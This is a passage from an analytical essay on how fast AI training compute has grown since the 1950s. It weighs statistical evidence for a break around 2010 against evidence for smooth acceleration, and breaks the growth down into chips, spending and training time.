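Taken at face value, the early data favour some acceleration, but not enough to explain growth after 2010. If the growth rate rose linearly, it would have to increase by 0.0136 OOM a year each year to match the averages before and after 2010, more than three times as fast as the early data suggest. In the fitted curve, growth in 2010 is 1.9x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.4x, far below the 4.4x average of the next twelve years. Without a separate change around 2010, growth could have reached that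 average only if the acceleration itself sped up sharply, as in the hyperbola, which reaches 2.4x a year in 2010.

### A long pause and two unusual models

Early growth also doesn't look smooth. No model in the table used more compute than the 1960 perceptron until NETtalk in 1987. The record then rose more than 600-fold in five years, to 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992. It grew about 3.7x a year over that period, not much slower than the average after 2010.

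This pattern looks more like a stall followed by catching up than a gradual acceleration. The timing fits the revival of neural networks after 1986, when researchers popularised backpropagation, the method used for the backward pass in training. The pattern also casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion that AI winters had little effect on training compute. The length of the stall is uncertain because the table has estimates for only nine of the 19 notable models from 1961 to 1986, and a large run among the other ten would shorten it. The figures for the 1959–60 systems could also be too high.

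A stall like this can be mistaken for smooth acceleration, because a straight line fitted across a flat stretch and a later surge passes above the models in the middle, as it would if growth had been accelerating all along. The five models from 1975 to October 1986 lie below the line fitted to all 62 models, by factors of 6 to 60. In the earlier example, the gap in 1981 ranged from a factor of 45 for the hyperbola to 500,000 for the linearly rising growth rate. The five models are therefore hard to reconcile with a growth rate that has risen linearly since the 1950s, but they don't distinguish mild acceleration from a stall.

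The two Google language models from 2007 matter most for the record-setters. They are based on counts of how often sequences of words occur, rather than on neural networks. According to Epoch AI, Google used 400 processors for one and 1,500 for the other. Training the larger model took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times as much as AlexNet five years later, and no model in the table exceeded it until 2013. Sevilla and colleagues' data evidently lacked these models, since their line for record-setters after 2009 starts at only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

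With the Google models included, the compute record grew 2.4x a year from 1987 to 2007 and 3.0x a year from then until Grok 4 in 2025. Without them, it grew 1.7x a year from 1987 to the start of 2010 and 5.0x a year afterwards. So the size of the break in the record depends heavily on whether the Google models, which are word-counting systems, belong in the same series as neural networks. It also depends on the starting date. From the 1960 perceptron to 2007, the record grew only 1.6x a year, even with the Google models. Across all notable models, dropping the two Google models lowers the pre-2010 growth rate only from 0.18 to 0.17 OOM a year.

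## Statistical tests for a change of rate after 2010

If the growth of training compute has been accelerating smoothly since the 1950s, it should have kept accelerating after 2010. Data from this period are dense enough for researchers to fit competing curves. The first three analyses, done between 2018 and 2022 on overlapping sets of models, disagreed. One found extremely fast growth, another found a stall, and the third found two separate trends.

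### A boom, a stall and two trends

OpenAI's 2018 study, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sixfold rise over the same period.

By 2021 the trend in OpenAI's chart seemed to have ended. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer experiments to the chart and found that training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's,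 costing $0.2–1.5 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues argued in 2022 that the OpenAI and Lyzhov studies did not separate two groups of models. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began training a few models with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the existing trend. Compute for these "large-scale" models doubled about every ten months, while compute for the rest continued to double about every six months. OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it started among ordinary models and ended among large-scale ones. Lyzhov compared the largest models of 2017 and 2020, which were both in the slower-growing large-scale group.

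The team also refitted its own data over OpenAI's period, with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, as the dividing point:

| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |

The doubling time in the first row is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months. But growth is faster in each part than over the whole period, which is possible only if the level dropped between them. The first fitted line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold fall. The split comes just after several very large game-playing systems, which pull up the end of the first line. Splitting the record at a famous model therefore risks measuring the effect of that model instead of the trend.

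Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in their division of the models into two groups. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then found a statistical threshold that selected the same models. Other thresholds gave similar growth rates, but this does not show whether there were really two groups.

A split at 2016 is more useful here because the curves discussed earlier make different predictions for the two halves. The table shows the team's doubling times for all models, converted to yearly growth factors.

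| | 2010–2016 | 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured (95% interval) | 4.8 (2.7–8.4) | 3.5 (2.3–5.5) |
| Kink at 2010 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Rate rising linearly | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Rate rising exponentially | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 2.9 | 6.6 |

The central estimate of the growth rate fell rather than rose from the first half of the period to the second. However, only the hyperbola's prediction lies outside an interval, and the prediction from an exponentially rising rate is barely inside. The 20 models in the first half and 79 in the second are too few to distinguish a constant rate from a mild acceleration.

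### How Epoch AI compared the curves

In 2024, Epoch AI ran a more formal comparison on 333 notable models from January 2010 to May 2024. It fitted a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential and a hyperbola. For the two curves with a break, it tried different dates and kept the best-scoring one that left at least ten models on each side.

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits better, because it can bend to follow random scatter. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty:

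BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of models, and *L* the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data would be if the fitted curve were right. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds ln 333 = 5.8 points, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that. If two curves seemed equally plausible beforehand, a lead of *d* points gives odds of roughly e^(*d*/2) to 1 in favor of the lower-scoring curve. A two-point lead gives odds of less than 3 to 1, and a ten-point lead about 150 to 1.

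Cross-validation tests prediction directly. The analyst divides the data into ten parts, fits the curve to nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this for each part. The score is the average squared error, so a curve that fits the noise should score badly. However, the parts are usually chosen at random, in which case the AI models left out come from the same years as those used in the fit, so curves that agree up to the present and diverge later will score about the same.

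Epoch AI also refitted all four curves to each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, using the same resampling method as the 2022 paper. If the best curve often changes from sample to sample, the result depends on a few particular AI models.

### Notable models: no clear winner

| Curve | BIC | Samples in which it beat the simple exponential | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1351.9 | – | 3.27 |
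| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 24% | 3.24 |
| Kinked exponential | 1358.1 | 42% | 3.27 |
| Discontinuous exponential | 1361.3 | 46% | 3.28 |

The simple exponential has the best BIC, but it beats the hyperbola by only 2.7 points, which corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 in its favor. Their prediction errors are almost identical. An error of 3.27 means that a typical AI model's training compute is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 65, away from the fitted line. That much scatter makes a slight bend hard to see.

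The kink's 6.2-point deficit is less decisive than it looks, because most of it depends on the parameter count. The published scores and significance tests imply that Epoch AI counted three extra parameters for the kink, but the kink's formula needs only two, a second growth rate and a break date. With two, the deficit would shrink to 0.4 points, practically a tie. The stricter count is defensible, because searching over many break dates gives the curve more chances to fit noise than one ordinary parameter would.

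The bootstrap percentages probably overstate the evidence for a break. Bootstrap samples include some models more than once, and a break whose date can vary may be fitted to a cluster of these repeats. A real change of rate should produce similar dates across samples, but the fitted dates ranged from November 2013 to October 2023. In some samples the second segment covered only a few months and implied growth of more than 100,000x a year.

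If anything, growth in the training compute of notable models has accelerated. The best-fitting change of rate is in December 2018, after which compute grew 5.6x a year, compared with 4.1x a year over the whole period.

### Frontier models: a slowdown around 2018

For frontier models, meaning the ten largest at any given time, the result was much clearer and supported the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI fitted the curves with and without AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master. The last column gives growth after the break, or over the whole period for the simple exponential.

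| Curve | BIC with both AlphaGo models | BIC without them | Growth a year, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 239.3 | 222.4 | 5.3 |
| Kinked exponential | 201.4 | 201.5 | 4.2 |
| Discontinuous exponential | 195.1 | 203.2 | 4.8 |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | 261.6 | – |

Without the AlphaGo models, the kinked exponential scores 21 points better than the simple exponential, and it was preferred in every bootstrap sample. The estimated break is in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Growth then slowed to 4.2x a year (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x). The discontinuous curve scores almost as well and shows a milder slowdown, so the data firmly support a change but not its exact form.

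The hyperbola never had the best score, and it scored 39 points worse than the simple exponential. Some hyperbolas are almost straight on a logarithmic chart, so the best one should have scored at most about 4.6 points worse, the penalty for one extra parameter in a sample of this size. The fitting procedure evidently never reached these hyperbolas, so the 39-point gap is evidence only against strongly accelerating ones.

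The slowdown is better evidence against an accelerating curve. When growth slows, such a curve can fit no better than a straight line, and here even the straight line fit the data much worse than the alternative. This also applies to the gentler accelerations that Epoch AI didn't test.

#### The AlphaGo problem

Epoch AI preferred the results without the two AlphaGo models, which are unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI also left them out of a later analysis of Chinese models. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. With them, the kinked curve grows only 3.3x a year after the break.

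The estimates for these models have since changed substantially. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's current table of notable models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. The new figure may leave out the simulated games. With that figure, AlphaGo Zero would be the fifth-largest model in the table at its release and no longer an outlier.

The slowdown remains with the lower figures. Excluding Google's two word-counting models from 2007, the record in the current table grew 7.0x a year from September 2010 to September 2016, when Google published its neural translation system GNMT. It rose by only a third in total over the next three years. From GNMT to Grok 4, in July 2025, it grew 3.6x a year.

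But GNMT is a high point, so splitting the data there exaggerates the contrast. Splitting it at the start of 2018 instead gives growth of 5.0x a year before and 4.5x a year after. GNMT's compute is also uncertain. OpenAI's 2018 estimate, which is close to the current one, includes a factor of 32 because the production system used far more data than the version in the paper. OpenAI knew only that this factor should be between 10 and 100.

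#### Other definitions of the frontier

In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) also found a slowdown under a different definition. The analysis included models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a slowdown fit better than a straight one by 32 BIC points, and Lohn calls a difference of 5 to 10 points strong evidence.

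This rule is sensitive to outliers, because one model with unusually high compute raises the threshold for all later ones. With AlphaGo Zero at its old estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule would exclude every later model below 2 × 10²² FLOP. That would include RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 large language model, even though only one earlier model in the current table used more compute.

The growth rate also depends on the definition of a large-scale model. In its 2022 paper, the team counted models as large-scale if they were at least 0.76 standard deviations above others of their time. When Epoch AI applied that rule to its 2024 data, it found growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, compared with 5.3x for the running top ten. For top groups of five to 20 models, growth stayed between 5.2x and 5.4x, and a curve with a break fit best every time.

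#### Language models and individual companies

Growth in training compute slowed later for language models than for the frontier as a whole. For the ten largest language models at any time, a kink in June 2020 scores 136.3, compared with 151.2 for the simple exponential and 169.9 for the hyperbola. Growth had been well above its 10x average since June 2017, and it fell to 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x) after the kink. By then, language models had caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

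Epoch AI's results for Google DeepMind's largest models show why it used more than one test. The discontinuous curve beat the simple exponential by 34 BIC points but was worse at predicting models left out of the fit, with a cross-validation error of 1.50 compared with 1.37. Epoch AI kept the simple exponential, with growth of 4.9x a year.

### Why the two samples disagree

The two samples' growth rates differ most clearly before GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models between 2010 and June 2020. From 2010 to May 2024, the rates were 4.1x and 5.3x. The gap between the largest models and the rest therefore widened during the 2010s and has narrowed since.

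Scatter explains part of the difference in certainty. The training compute of frontier models typically differs from its trend line by a factor of about 5, compared with 65 for all notable models, so a change in growth rate of the same size is much easier to detect among frontier models. Scatter does not explain why the samples lean in opposite directions.

A changing mix of models could explain the apparent acceleration among notable models. The table below compares medians from Epoch AI's current data for three two-year periods, spaced six years apart.

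| Group | 2011–2012 | 2017–2018 | 2023–2024 | Growth a year, first interval | Growth a year, second interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Without language models | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Growth sped up overall, from 2.1x to 7.5x a year, but slowed slightly outside language. Only one of the 13 models in the first period is a language model, compared with 27 of the 44 in the second and 86 of the 118 in the third. Many of the language models from 2017–2018 are small networks that researchers trained on standard collections of text, while those from 2023–2024 include most of the industry's largest systems. The median training compute of language models grew about 12x a year between 2017–2018 and 2023–2024.

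These are medians of small groups, so the exact rates are unreliable, but they still show that language models first lowered the overall median and then raised it. The 2022 paper included only 36 language models for the whole period from 2009, which may be why the growth rate it estimated did not rise after 2016.

A different selection effect may exaggerate the slowdown at the frontier. The database has so few models from the early 2010s that an ordinary one could easily rank among the ten largest. Of the 62 models from 2021 in the current table, only 16 ranked in the top ten when they came out. As the number of models grew, the top ten became more exceptional, which would add to measured growth early in the period. This probably can't explain the whole slowdown, since the training compute of the single largest model also grew more slowly after 2016.

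Both selection effects make the growth rate look less steady than it was. They exaggerate the acceleration among notable models and the slowdown among frontier models.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's headline figure for growth in training compute since 2010 is 4.4x a year. It also publishes a regression on 428 notable models up to September 2025, which gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Both figures are higher than the 4.1x estimated in 2024. The increase could reflect a slight acceleration, but it could also come from the revised estimates and the new rules for which models count as notable. Epoch AI still cites the 2024 comparison as its reason for fitting a straight line, and does not appear to have repeated it with the newer data.

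Epoch AI's dashboard puts growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The 2024 analysis found the same rate for mid-2020 to May 2024. More than two years later, the estimate shows no sign of acceleration.

Changes over one or two years are very weak evidence of a trend. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states over AI, reports that the median compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The 48-fold jump mostly reflects which models entered the database, since the largest known training run did not grow in 2024.

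### Why these tests cannot settle what happened in 2010

A constant growth rate after 2010 could follow either a sudden change in that year or, almost as well, a gradual speed-up that began around 2000 and ended by 2012. Telling them apart requires knowing how fast compute grew before 2010, but Epoch AI's fits start in that year. The fits also require ten models on each side of a break, so they cannot place one in 2010 itself. Evidence of acceleration after 2010 would not rule out a sudden change in 2010, because both could have happened.

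The tests can exclude only curves that must keep accelerating strongly to explain both periods. One is the hyperbola fitted earlier to the averages before and after 2010, which predicts growth of about 39x a year between February 2022 and May 2024. Epoch AI measured 4.4x a year for notable models over that period, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval includes both the 7.8x predicted by the exponentially rising rate and the 5.5x predicted by the linearly rising one.

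Even the whole period since 2010 provides only a weak test. With 333 models spread evenly over 14 years and a scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the standard error on the yearly change in the growth rate is about 0.013 OOM a year. The linearly rising rate would increase by 0.0136 each year, about one standard error, so data on notable models would be unlikely to reveal the increase even if it were real. The exponentially rising rate would increase by about 0.03 each year on average, or 2.4 standard errors, which the data could detect but not reliably.

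## What made compute grow faster: hardware, spending and longer runs

A model's training compute depends on how fast each chip is, how many chips the developer uses, how long they run, and how much of their peak speed they achieve. If training compute began to grow faster around 2010, at least one of these must have grown faster too. Chips kept improving at roughly their old pace, but the evidence suggests that developers started using far more of them and running them for longer.

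### Growth rates that add up

The second estimation method described earlier multiplies the same four quantities:

*C* = *P* × *N* × *T* × *U*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* the peak speed of a chip, *N* the number of chips, *T* the training time and *U* utilisation. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the growth rates in OOMs a year simply add:

*g*(*C*) = *g*(*P*) + *g*(*N*) + *g*(*T*) + *g*(*U*)

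Using more chips speeds up compute growth only while the number of chips keeps rising. A laboratory that moves once from one chip to a thousand gains three OOMs, equal to 4.7 years of growth at the post-2010 rate, but its compute then grows at its old rate again. Better utilisation can't sustain growth for long either, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 10% to 50% equals only about 13 months of growth at the post-2010 rate.

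Epoch AI fitted trends to the other three components for the ten largest models at any time since 2018. The intervals below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap samples.

| Component | Growth a year | Interval | OOMs a year | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71 | 0.18 | 33% |
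| Product of the three | 3.65x | – | 0.56 | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74–4.62 | 0.62 | – |

The product is lower than the direct measurement because Epoch AI lacks data on some components for some models. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is not significantly different from 4.17x. Utilisation may also have contributed, but Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x.

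The results depend only slightly on the choice of models and dates. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounts for 48% of growth instead of 40%. Starting in 2017 raises growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year.

Growth of 1.41x a year is a doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law. Even in the era of specialised AI chips, faster chips alone would have increased training compute by 0.15 OOM (1.41x) a year, slightly less than the 0.17 OOM that Sevilla and colleagues found for all training compute before 2010. Most of the rest came from chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run), which grew 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6x a year.

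Chip-hours can't have grown 2.6x a year for long. Training Llama 2-70B took 1.72 million chip-hours in 2023, and projecting back at that rate gives a single chip-hour by mid-2008. Llama 2-70B was not the largest model of its time, but starting from a run 30 times larger moves the date back by less than four years. Growth in chip-hours must therefore have been much slower before the mid-2000s, though the speed-up could have been sudden or gradual.

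### Little growth in hardware use before 2010

Sevilla and colleagues noted that growth in training compute before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law. If faster hardware explains nearly all of that growth, then researchers in 2009 were using about as many processors for about as long as researchers in the 1950s, and the budget for a training run had grown little. This is an inference from compute alone, because no one appears to have compiled the budgets of early training runs.

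The fitted trend rises by 9.86 OOMs between 1952 and 2010. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of computer speed every two years, accounts for 8.7 of them. That leaves a 13-fold increase in the use of hardware over 58 years, or less than 5% a year. However, the 95% interval for the early doubling time is consistent with anything from a 16,000-fold increase to a 110-fold decrease. If computers instead doubled in speed every 18 months, another common version of Moore's law, the use of hardware fell about 60-fold.

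Even a 16,000-fold increase would mean growth of only 1.18x a year, far below the recent 2.6x. The comparison therefore doesn't show that budgets were flat, only that any growth in the use of hardware was slow.

### Supercomputers slowed down

Better hardware probably didn't cause the change around 2010, because the world's fastest computers did not start improving faster then. The TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, using Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) found that the speed of the 500th-ranked machine grew 1.91x a year until 2008 and 1.55x a year afterwards. Growth in the list's average speed began to slow in about 2013.

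The list's editors traced the slowdown to the number of processors in a new machine, which grew 1.29x a year until 2008 but only 1.07x a year after that. Speed per processor grew at a steady 1.45x a year. This breakdown excludes machines with graphics chips or other accelerators, but the growth rates for the full list include them.

The slowdown continued in later lists. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found that the average machine stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008, and pointed to the cost of electricity and the power limits of existing buildings. In 2019, The Next Platform reported that even the top machine's growth had started to flatten. Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's editors, blamed the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems, the fewest ever, compared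 with an average of about 190 per list until 2012. The fastest machine, China's LineShine, reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The top speed grew about 1.8x a year from 1993 to 2015 and 1.4x a year from 2015 to 2026.

Growth in supercomputer performance slowed just as growth in AI training compute sped up. Buyers of both kinds of machine had access to much the same chip technology, but supercomputer centres almost stopped adding processors while AI developers added more every year. The supercomputer list includes only machines with a Linpack result, so it misses many of the clusters that companies use for AI.

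The table shows how long four early training runs would have taken on the fastest TOP500 machine from around the same time, at its Linpack speed.

| Training run | FLOP | Fastest machine | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1993: 6.0 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 5 minutes |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2015: 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 14 seconds |
| GNMT, 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 2015: 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 2.3 days |
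| Grok 4, 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2026: 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 7.2 years |

The 2015 machine is newer than AlexNet, but interpolation suggests that the fastest computer of 2012 would have needed only about a minute to train it. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer of 2002, could have done the same number of operations in under four hours. So between 1992 and 2012, the compute used to train prominent neural networks grew more slowly than the speed of supercomputers. Google's larger word-counting model of 2007 was an exception, but it would have taken only about an hour on the fastest machine of its day.

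These times are rough. Real applications run more slowly than Linpack, which makes the times too short. But Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while AI chips work mostly with much shorter ones, so the last row exaggerates how far AI has moved ahead, though not by enough to explain a change from seconds to years.

### Graphics chips and deep networks, 2005–2012

AlexNet's main ingredients came together over about seven years. Manufacturers designed graphics chips to draw images for video games, which takes many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard explained in 2005 how useful these chips could be for large machine-learning models, according to Sevilla and colleagues. In 2006, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used them to train convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns in every part of an image, to process documents.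 Catanzaro and colleagues used them in 2008 to train support-vector machines, an alternative to neural networks. In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained a neural network with 100 million parameters on graphics chips.

Successful deep networks followed in several fields. In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues greatly improved on earlier results for recognising handwritten digits. Their networks had up to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output), compared with eight in AlexNet. The same year, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat every competing method on a language task based on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Speech researchers were moving to deep networks between 2009 and early 2012. Cireșan's group won a competition to recognise traffic signs before AlexNet appeared in September 2012.

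AlexNet then beat earlier methods by a wide margin on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, without a jump in compute. Epoch AI estimates that it used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about nine times as much as Mikolov's model two years earlier. Google had used more, 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for an image network published in July 2012. Three other models from mid-to-late 2012, including one for speech, were trained with between half and twice as much compute as AlexNet.

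The compute of these prominent models grew fastest after AlexNet. It rose about 3x a year between Mikolov's model and AlexNet, then 11x a year between AlexNet and Google's GNMT, a 14,000-fold increase in four years. These rates compare hand-picked models, so they are only a rough guide, but they fit a change in who was paying. Google produced two of the 18 notable models from 2010 to 2012 in Epoch AI's table, and universities and research institutes produced the rest. Since January 2013, companies have helped produce every record-setting model except two from Oxford in September 2014.

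The switch to graphics chips cannot by itself explain the faster growth since 2010. Even if it made training 50 times faster, that one-time gain would equal only 2.6 years of growth at the post-2010 rate. Graphics chips also made deep networks practical, and the results gave companies a reason to buy more of the chips.

The speedup looks more like gradual adoption of deep learning than a single event. Researchers in vision, speech and language each had early successes, and companies scaled up training only after seeing them. AlexNet probably sped this up, but growth in compute would still have changed over several years even if each group had switched to deep learning overnight.

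### How fast spending has grown

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of spending. It covers models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest at release. Its main measure is the cost of electricity for each final training run plus the value the hardware lost during that run. It also estimates what developers would have paid to rent the chips from a cloud provider or to buy them.

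| Measure of cost | Growth a year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of hardware value, plus energy | 2.4x | 2.0–2.9 | 41 |
| The same, without Google's TPUs | 3.0x | 2.4–3.7 | 22 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5x | 2.1–3.1 | 36 |
| Buying the hardware | 2.5x | 2.1–3.0 | 40 |

TPUs are AI chips that Google makes for itself and doesn't sell, so their cost is uncertain. The choice of measure affects the estimated cost of training much more than how fast that cost grows. GPT-4 cost $40 million to train by the main measure, but buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million.

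The main estimate fits the breakdown by component. Chip-hours grew 2.6x a year and costs grew 2.4x, as expected if the price of a chip-hour stayed roughly constant while each hour delivered more computation. The match is only approximate because the two analyses cover different years.

Spending accounts for most of the growth in compute. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips deliver 1.38x more computation per dollar each year. With spending growing 2.4x a year, compute would then grow 3.3x a year, but Epoch AI measured 4.2x at the frontier after 2018. Part of the gap probably arises because the chip figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the gains from switching to shorter numbers.

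Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5x a year, and reports that performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the dashboard's estimate that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year. If costs grow 3.5x a year and compute 5x, spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in compute, compared with about 61% if costs grow 2.4x and compute 4.2x.

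The difference between 2.4x and 3.5x does not establish that spending is accelerating. The dashboard gives neither an uncertainty interval for its 3.5x figure nor the period it covers, and the figure is within the range that Cottier and colleagues found without TPUs. For the years up to 2023, 2.4x is the better-documented estimate.

### Catching up with unused compute

Frontier training compute grew faster before about 2018 than after, which neither a single change around 2010 nor a smooth acceleration would predict. Epoch AI suggested that there was a "compute overhang" in 2010, meaning that AI experiments were small compared with what existing computers could handle. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by buying more graphics chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI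 said it was not confident in this explanation.

The comparison with supercomputers supports the first half of the idea. A well-known training run in 2012 used about as much compute as the fastest supercomputer could deliver in a minute, so existing hardware left room for training compute to grow by several orders of magnitude. AI researchers could not simply use that machine, but the compute was available to someone with enough money to buy it. Budgets also started very low. If the cost of frontier training had grown 2.4x a year until GPT-4, a run at the start of 2010 would have cost about $400.

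Some evidence also points to a limit near 10²² FLOP. In Epoch AI's table, the record stalled just below that level for three years after GNMT. Nvidia's Megatron models passed 10²² FLOP in September 2019, and by the following May, GPT-3 had reached 3.1 × 10²³. A pause followed by a 36-fold rise in less than a year is what one might expect if developers first had to build larger clusters. But on older estimates for the AlphaGo models, DeepMind had already passed the supposed limit in 2017.

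Sevilla and colleagues listed several other possible explanations for slower growth among the largest models, including a global chip shortage, limited budgets and unpublished models. The shortage began in 2020, so it can't explain a slowdown around 2018. They also noted that dividing a model among many chips was difficult and often required a dedicated engineering team, which fits well with Epoch AI's account.

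If the overhang explanation is right, the growth rate rose around 2010, stayed unusually high while developers caught up, and then fell to whatever pace new hardware and rising budgets allowed. Forecasters should then give less weight to growth in the 2010s, because developers could use up the overhang only once.

### A new source of growth, or growth that feeds itself

A sudden break and a gradual acceleration both have plausible causes. A break would follow if a new source of growth appeared. Before 2010, compute grew mainly because chips improved. Once researchers knew that larger networks worked better, developers also began to use more chips and longer runs each year. The new growth rate is the old one plus the growth rate of chip-hours, and it stays constant as long as both of those rates do.

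A single increase in budgets would raise the level of compute but not its long-run growth rate, so this argument has to explain why spending would keep multiplying. One possible reason is that developers expect further gains from scale but cannot scale up all at once. They have to build clusters and learn to run them, and mistakes are expensive. OpenAI found an error in how it had filtered GPT-3's data only after training, and could not afford to train the model again. If developers can safely make their largest run only a few times larger each year, compute will grow roughly exponentially.

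Smooth acceleration could come from feedback. A successful model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for a larger training run, which produces an even more successful model. Early successes such as DeepMind's game-playing systems brought mostly publicity, but OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. The sums have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

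However, feedback accelerates growth only if a larger budget raises the *percentage* growth rate. If twice the spending brings in twice as much new money, spending grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. Let *S* be spending on the largest training run, and suppose its percentage growth rate is proportional to *S*^*b*. Growth is then exponential if *b* = 0 and hyperbolic if *b* is above 0.

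Even small values of *b* greatly affect growth. Suppose spending was growing 2.4x a year in mid-2020. If *b* = 0.1, each tenfold rise in spending raises the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude a year, by about a quarter. Spending would then be growing 6.3x a year by mid-2026 and would reach infinity in late 2031. If *b* = 0.2, it would have reached infinity in early 2026, so feedback that strong did not persist.

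The compute data do not yet rule out the weaker version, so growth may have accelerated somewhat. If performance per dollar improved by 0.17 OOM a year, *b* = 0.1 implies that compute grew by an average of 4.3x a year from mid-2020 to mid-2024, and 5.1x a year from mid-2020 to mid-2026. Both figures lie within the 90% intervals around Epoch AI's estimates for frontier language models, which are about 5x a year for each period. A constant growth rate fits at least as well and needs only proportional feedback.

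More spending also can't keep making training runs longer indefinitely. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI estimates that runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in frontier compute would fall from 4.8x to about 3.4x a year. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.4x a year instead of 1.7x.

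## The same question in computing performance and economic growth

Researchers have also debated whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps in two longer series: computing performance since the nineteenth century and world economic output since prehistory. Both now grow far faster than they did at the start. These debates began well before the one over training compute, and they show how much researchers can learn by fitting curves to such data.

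### Six records of information technology

The study by Nagy and colleagues, the source of several of the curves described earlier, used six data series that Koh and Magee compiled in 2006. They cover storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each measured once in physical terms and once per dollar. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Each series includes only the devices that set a record, so the team did not need data on every machine.

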